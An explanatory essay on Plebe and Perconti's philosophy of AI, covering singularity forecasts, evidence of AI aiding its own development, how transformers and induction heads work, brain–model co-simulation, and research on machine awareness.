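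They had also expected progress to come from imitating the brain, and considered brain-like computer chips, such as those IBM was developing, one of the main ways to build intelligent machines. They dismissed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, partly because it ignored how the brain works. They wrongly thought it searched a database of grandmaster games at every move, when it mainly looked ahead through possible moves. Deep learning took the general idea of connected units from the brain, but its engineers mostly chose methods because they performed well. So even if brain modelling has produced nothing to match Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, that did not hold AI back.

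In their later book *The Future of the Artificial Mind* (2022), Plebe and Perconti accepted that deep learning had brought a renaissance after "decades of stagnation", and that machines could now surpass people at visual recognition. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI connected this change with models that reason step by step and with new training priorities, so the faster rise is evidence against a general slowdown but not necessarily evidence that AI was improving itself.

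### Does AI speed up its own development?

"Not one" is also out of date. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor program found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of binary numbers in 47 multiplications, where the best method known before took 49. But designing an algorithm is only part of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

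Anthropic has published the most. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's September estimate for work done in August. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Claude also seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 on a test of such decisions, taken from difficult points in real research sessions.

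None of this shows how much faster the research goes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described the gain from AI assistance as significant but probably less than a doubling. How much productivity gains speed up progress is also disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed, which implies about a fortyfold speed-up in people's work. Redwood Research counters in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up might be enough.

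Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a broader claim in November 2026. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

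Rapid releases are weak evidence of self-improvement because they can have other causes. AI now clearly helps to build AI, which Plebe and Perconti saw no sign of in 2012. But neither Kavukcuoglu's remarks nor Anthropic's figures show the runaway acceleration that Good predicted.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the singularity will come. David Thorstad makes the argument that Yudkowsky attributed to Plebe and Perconti. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, fifty years of improving hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, replies to recent sceptics with philosophical and empirical arguments. It defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress that follows once AI can contribute to AI research. A machine might do that without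 consciousness or a social life, so Plebe and Perconti's points about the human mind are much weaker objections to a singularity defined this way.

### The bearer problem

Plebe and Perconti revised their position in *Plurality: The End of Singularity?* (2020), where they proposed a "pluralistic" view. They based it on AI's many subdomains, which can combine, and on AI's spread through society in smart devices and the internet.

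In 2012 they expected a slowdown because the number of subdomains was growing. In 2020 they saw that growth as a possible source of a new kind of singularity, because a combination of abilities may do things that none of them can do separately. They still did not expect this to lead to the usual superintelligence, because of what they called the bearer problem, the separation of intentional content from whoever produces it. Intentional content is what a thought or statement is about, such as the belief that a bridge is closed. Normally somebody holds that belief, and others can ask why.

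If hundreds of phones are moving slowly near a bridge, a program might infer that the bridge is closed, and a navigation app might send drivers another way. The advice is intelligent and useful, yet perhaps nobody thought that the bridge was closed. Plebe and Perconti feared that such cases could together form a "broken intelligence", which nobody owns or uses.

The bearer problem reverses an idea from *The Extended Mind* (1998), which they cited. In that paper, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Its contents belong to him even though they are outside his head, whereas in the bearer problem there is no person for the contents to belong to.

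"Nobody owns or uses" is too strong a description of most AI today. A company runs the navigation app and drivers use it. It is more plausible that some intelligent content has no one who believes it, but this is not new. Market prices have long combined information that no single trader has. AI could add such content in the form of sentences and reasons, which people are used to treating as somebody's opinion.

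*The Future of the Artificial Mind* develops the idea for a wider audience. Much of the book is a history of AI and its relations with cognitive science, including a chapter on deep learning called "An Unexpected Renaissance Age". It also discusses daily life, such as whether people will fall in love with androids and what it will be like to be a passenger in a self-driving car. In the last chapter, Plebe and Perconti consider the hypothesis that intelligence will soon be everywhere but its bearer will be hard to identify, making it an intelligence without accountability. They present this with some caution, remarking that predicting the future seems closer to magic than to science.

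Accountability may be possible even without a bearer. If a self-driving car makes an error at a junction, a court may be able to hold the manufacturer liable without finding anyone who believed that the road was clear. Accountability depends more on the law and on whether investigators can trace a decision to a particular system and the company behind it. Their forecast is most plausible where such tracing is difficult, for example when one company's model acts on another's data through a device made by a third.

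## Language models, Turing and consciousness, 2019–2026

Deep learning contradicted Plebe's forecast of a slowdown. It also presented him with a new puzzle, since engineers could build networks that worked far better than anyone could explain. He first studied deep learning in general, then turned with colleagues at Messina to the language models behind chatbots. They argued that the pressing question was now how machines perform so well, rather than whether they can think. By 2024 he was also asking whether such models have any form of awareness.

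### Why does deep learning work?

In *The Unbearable Shallow Understanding of Deep Learning* (2019), Plebe and Giorgio Grasso, his collaborator since the orange-picking robot, examined two common explanations for deep learning's success, faster computers and findings from neuroscience, and considered both relevant but insufficient. A faster computer makes it possible to train a larger network, for example, but does not explain why the network then recognises photographs it was not trained on. They thought mathematics was the most promising route to an explanation, although the results so far were scattered and covered only limited kinds of network. Segessenmann and colleagues still cited them in *Assessing deep learning* (2023) for the view that theoretical insight was shallow.

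Plebe and Perconti discussed the consequences of deep learning for psychology in *Deep learning and cognitive science* (2020). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they held that deep learning could help explain the mind even though engineers had developed it for practical purposes.

*From Coding to Curing* (2023), which Plebe wrote with the philosopher Nicola Angius, is about how engineers decide what a system does. "Curing" is their word for taking care of the training data. A programmer might write a rule that a car must brake for cyclists, and a colleague can check the code against the rule. If a trained network misses cyclists at night, the engineers may add night-time photographs and retrain it without changing the program. Angius and Plebe concluded that such a network cannot be correct in the usual sense of meeting a specification, and that engineers can only test how well it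 performs. But engineers can still specify how often a network may miss a cyclist, even if they can't prove it will meet that limit.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

Plebe's fullest work on language models is *Making sense of transformer success* (2025), written with Angius, Perconti and Alessandro Acciai. Plebe supervised Acciai's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models as Cognitive and Psychology Tools* (2025). Most language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It processes all the words of a text together, whereas earlier networks such as Elman's took in one word at a time and tended to lose information about distant words.

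The program first divides the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers:

$$\vec x_i = W_E(t_i)+p(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $W_E$ is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and $p(i)$ encodes the token's position. Training sets the numbers in the table, which come to reflect meaning. Subtracting the vector for "male" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "female" gives a vector closer to "queen" than to any other word.

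Next, a step called attention combines information from different tokens:

$$\vec a_i = W_O W_V X\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\,X^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,\vec x_i\right)$$

$X$ contains the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and $D$ is the length of each vector. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current token's vector into a "query", and $W_K$ turns every token's vector into a "key". Multiplying the query by a key gives a score for how relevant the key's token is. $W_V$ extracts the information to pass on, called the "value", and $W_O$ converts the result into a form the rest of the network can use. Training sets all four matrices. Angius and colleagues warn against taking the names, including "attention", too literally.

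Suppose a model is processing "it" in "The cup fell because it", and multiplying the query for "it" by the keys for "cup" and "fell" gives 4 and 0 (invented numbers). If $D$ is 4, dividing by its square root gives scores of 2 and 0. Standard transformers then apply softmax, a function the formula leaves out, to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If we ignore the other words, "cup" gets 0.88 and "fell" gets 0.12, so the vector for "it" receives mostly information about the cup.

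Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Angius and colleagues describe each head as working on its own portion of the vectors, but in the standard design every head receives the whole vector and uses its own matrices to select from it. A small conventional network then processes the result before the next layer begins. After the last layer, the program calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

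The model learns all this by predicting the next token, but that task tells us little about what it has learned. When a network for a self-driving car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist in training, the error shows exactly which distinction the engineers want it to learn, whereas an error in predicting a word gives no such indication. Angius and colleagues quote the philosopher David Chalmers's comparison with evolution, which selects only for fitness but has produced sight and flight. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a language model just because it was trained to predict, but the comparison does not show which abilities the model has gained.

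### From "can" to "how"

Angius and colleagues consider it empirically established that machines have passed Turing's test. They want philosophers to move on from "can machines think?" to "how can machines think?" A reviewer objected that nobody can explain how machines think without first establishing that they do.

Their answer separates metaphysical from empirical possibility. Metaphysical possibility concerns what thinking essentially is, and philosophers explore it with imaginary cases such as zombies, beings physically identical to people but without experience. Empirical possibility concerns what has happened, because whatever has happened must be possible. Once aeroplanes flew, people could ask how this was possible, and the answer changed the idea of flight from something birds and bats do to something any object can do if it follows the same physical laws.

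The comparison with flight is weaker than it looks, because anyone could see that an aeroplane was flying, whereas a sceptic can accept that a language model gives good answers and still deny that it thinks. Angius and colleagues partly allow for this by taking no final position on whether machines really think and inviting sceptics to concede the point "for the sake of argument". They did not need to ask for this concession, because explaining how such simple components produce fluent and relevant answers is worthwhile whether or not this amounts to thinking.

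### Explaining abilities by smaller abilities

A functional explanation breaks an ability down into smaller ones. Blood circulation, for instance, depends on the heart pumping, which depends on the heart's valves and chambers. Angius and colleagues discuss three abilities that might help explain a model's command of language.

One is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical test, the listener hears that someone put chocolate in a drawer and left, and that somebody else then moved it. To pass, the listener must recognise that the first person will look in the drawer. Kosinski, at Stanford, gave language models such tasks in 2023. GPT-3.5 performed like a three-year-old child and GPT-4 like a seven-year-old, while models with fewer than 100 billion adjustable weights showed no such ability.

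Kim and Schuster tested whether models could keep track of objects. They described the contents of several boxes, reported a series of changes, and asked what was in one of the boxes. They used new material so that the models could not repeat patterns from their training data. GPT-3.5 answered correctly more than 90% of the time after one change, but just over 25% of the time after seven.

The third ability is property induction, extending a property from some categories to others. People who hear that cats have sesamoid bones are more willing to believe that lions have them than that giraffes do. Han and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 judged such arguments much as people did, with one exception. People are less convinced that all mammals have these bones when they hear that cats, lions and crocodiles have them than when they hear only about cats and lions. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5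 showed this effect.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting problem is that the tests do not identify any part of GPT-4 that represents a false belief. The philosopher Robert Cummins, whose account Angius and colleagues follow, required a functional explanation to identify the part of the system that performs each function. Until someone finds such a part, saying that the model has a theory of mind mainly redescribes the test result.

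### Induction heads

For an explanation in terms of parts, Angius and colleagues turn to 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who studied tiny transformers with only attention layers. In one-layer models, the main mechanism was copying, which makes a token that has already appeared more likely to recur. With two layers, a more useful mechanism emerged, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

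In the meaningless sequence "lamp fox river lamp", a head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. At the final "lamp", the induction head in the second layer produces a query that matches any position whose record is "lamp".

| Position | Token | Record from the first layer | Matches the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | no |
| 2 | fox | lamp | yes |
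| 3 | river | fox | no |
| 4 | lamp | river | no |

The match is at "fox", so the head copies that token's information forward and raises the probability that "fox" comes next. The mechanism requires no knowledge of lamps or foxes, but it needs more than one layer because, without the record, the key at position 2 contains nothing about "lamp".

Induction heads may help to explain in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task after a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that the two appear at the same point in training. When they altered the network to make induction heads easier to form, the change in in-context learning shifted accordingly. This intervention provides better evidence than the timing alone. But an induction head in its simplest form only continues a repeated pattern, which is much simpler than following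 an argument or tracking a false belief.

Angius and colleagues describe in-context learning as something like a "mechanism sketch", an explanation with some parts missing. They call the overall picture "scattered and modest". One technique for filling the gaps is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, but this is easier than interpreting the original activity, and they can trace how features affect one another.

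Researchers have since intervened in much larger models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they inserted the activity pattern for a known concept into a model and found that the model could sometimes report the insertion. Such experiments can link an ability that sounds psychological to a particular internal state, which the three functional tests did not do, but they do not provide a step-by-step mechanism like the one for induction heads.

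### Using the brain to explain the model

The group itself proposed the last kind of explanation, co-simulation, in *Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models* (2024) and developed it in *The Simulative Role of Neural Language Models in Brain Language Processing* (2024). Traditionally, a cognitive scientist forms a hypothesis about the mind, builds a program that embodies it, and compares the program's behaviour with people's. Plebe's cortical maps belong to this tradition. Transformers do not fit it, because engineers did not design them to imitate the brain and do not fully understand them. Angius and colleagues argue that researchers therefore use each system, the transformer and the brain, to investigate the other.

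Their main case is a study of 304 people who listened to recorded stories in a brain scanner. The collection contained 27 stories, each 7 to 56 minutes long. Caucheteux and colleagues gave the same stories to GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers. For each point in the brain, they found the weighted sum of the model's activity that best predicted the scanner's signal. The correlation between prediction and signal, called the brain score, was highest in areas involved in hearing and language.

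They then added information about words still to come in the story. This improved the predictions by 23% on average, and the best results came from words about eight positions ahead. The improvement suggests that the brain anticipates further ahead than the next word, which is all GPT-2 learns to predict. In a final experiment, they found that frontal areas of the cortex were linked to longer-range predictions than temporal areas, as they had expected from the brain's anatomy.

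Angius and colleagues see the cortex here as a model of the transformer, because its hierarchy suggested what to look for in the layers of GPT-2. They also point out that the formula for correlation is symmetrical, so either system can be used to predict the other. However, the weighted sum is not symmetrical, so a good result in one direction does not guarantee one in the other. Caucheteux and colleagues used GPT-2 to predict the brain, and they learned more about the brain than about GPT-2.

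Correlation also doesn't show that two systems work the same way. The readings of two thermometers in the same garden will rise and fall together even if one contains alcohol and the other an electronic sensor. Similarly, activity in a brain and a language model might correlate because both receive the same story, even if they process it differently. Later work has found a more detailed match but has not removed this difficulty. In a study summarised by Neuroscience News, researchers recorded directly from people's brains during a 30-minute story. Deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 corresponded to later brain activity, particularly in Broca's area, a region important for language.

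Angius and colleagues suggest intervention as an alternative, but knew of no comparison between models and brains that used it. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022), an earlier study they discuss, comes close. Caucheteux and King trained transformers of 32 designs, which differed in size, number of layers and training task. Changing one of these while keeping the others fixed can show what makes a model resemble the brain.

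The 2025 paper ends by attributing the success of language models to more elegant mathematics, not to imitation of the brain. This contrasts with what Plebe and Perconti expected in 2012.

### *Turing's Vision*

In *Turing's Vision* (2025), Perconti and Plebe attribute the current revolution in AI to a single idea of Turing's. They think this idea may undermine people's view of themselves more than those of Copernicus or Darwin did. According to the publisher's description, the idea is that intelligence is a way in which matter is functionally organised, and also something people naturally ascribe to whatever behaves in the right way.

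The second half goes back to *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* (2018), which they wrote with Domenica Bruni. In it they defended a "constructive anthropomorphism", which PhilPeople summarises as the view that treating other things as human-like is a natural attitude.

The halves do not obviously fit together. The first makes intelligence a fact about the machine, while the second seems to make it depend on the observer. If each were a definition of intelligence, the two would conflict over a well-organised machine running in a warehouse where nobody ascribes anything to it. They would also conflict over ELIZA, a 1960s program that people confided in even though it mostly turned their own sentences back into questions.

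The two accounts are compatible if organisation is what makes a machine intelligent and ascription is how people usually recognise intelligence. People can then be wrong, as they were about ELIZA. Daniel Dennett connects the two more closely. On his view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it will do, and its organisation explains why the predictions succeed. Treating ELIZA as a believer would soon give wrong predictions, so it would fail this test too.

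A shorter description of the book mentions only ascription, which it links to how people interpret language. Ascription alone would not support the book's claim that AI is eroding what seemed unique to humans, including creativity and moral responsibility, because people may readily call a machine creative when it is not. The book does not yet seem to have any independent reviews.

### Awareness and social relationships

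Even if intelligence partly depends on ascription, consciousness may not. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth assumes that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and that social or linguistic consensus does not determine it.

Plebe founded the International Center for Consciousness Studies (ICCS) in 2024 with Perconti and the philosopher Dmitry Volkov, in collaboration with the University of Messina. At its first conference, in Siena that June, Plebe gave a talk, "Forms of Awareness in Neural Language Models?", according to ICCS's conference programme (2024). Perconti spoke on "Social sentient beings", and Acciai presented a poster on whether language models have a narrative consciousness.

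The plural in Plebe's title matters because "awareness" can mean several things. In one sense, a system is aware of information if it can report it and use it for many purposes. This is close to the global workspace theory of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in which most processing is unconscious and a small part becomes available to the whole system. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the theory in connection with workspace findings in a language model. In another sense, awareness means felt experience. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concerns only a functional kind of awareness and explicitly sets aside subjective experience. Evidence that a system can report and use information is therefore not yet evidence that it has felt experience.

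Acciai, Perconti and Plebe also wrote *Social sentience in neural language models* for a workshop on artificial consciousness at a 2024 Italian AI conference. The title suggests that Plebe and Perconti now thought the social kind of consciousness they had discussed in 2011 was worth looking for in existing models. Perconti wrote further about the social roots of consciousness in a 2026 article of his own.

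Plebe's other recent work is more practical. *Neural language models as content analysis tools in psychology*, a forthcoming paper with Acciai and two other colleagues, examines whether models can help with diagnosis by judging how coherent people's accounts of their own lives are, which would not require the models to be aware of anything.

Plebe and Grasso took part in a symposium called "Do we need computations?" at a meeting on the island of Salina in September 2025, according to ICCS's *The Question of Consciousness* (2025). The centre's main project for 2026–2028 is on the metaphysics and moral philosophy of AI, with a focus on systems that form or shape lasting social relationships with people. The centre also plans to identify philosophical problems that arise in practice by working with companies that develop or use AI.
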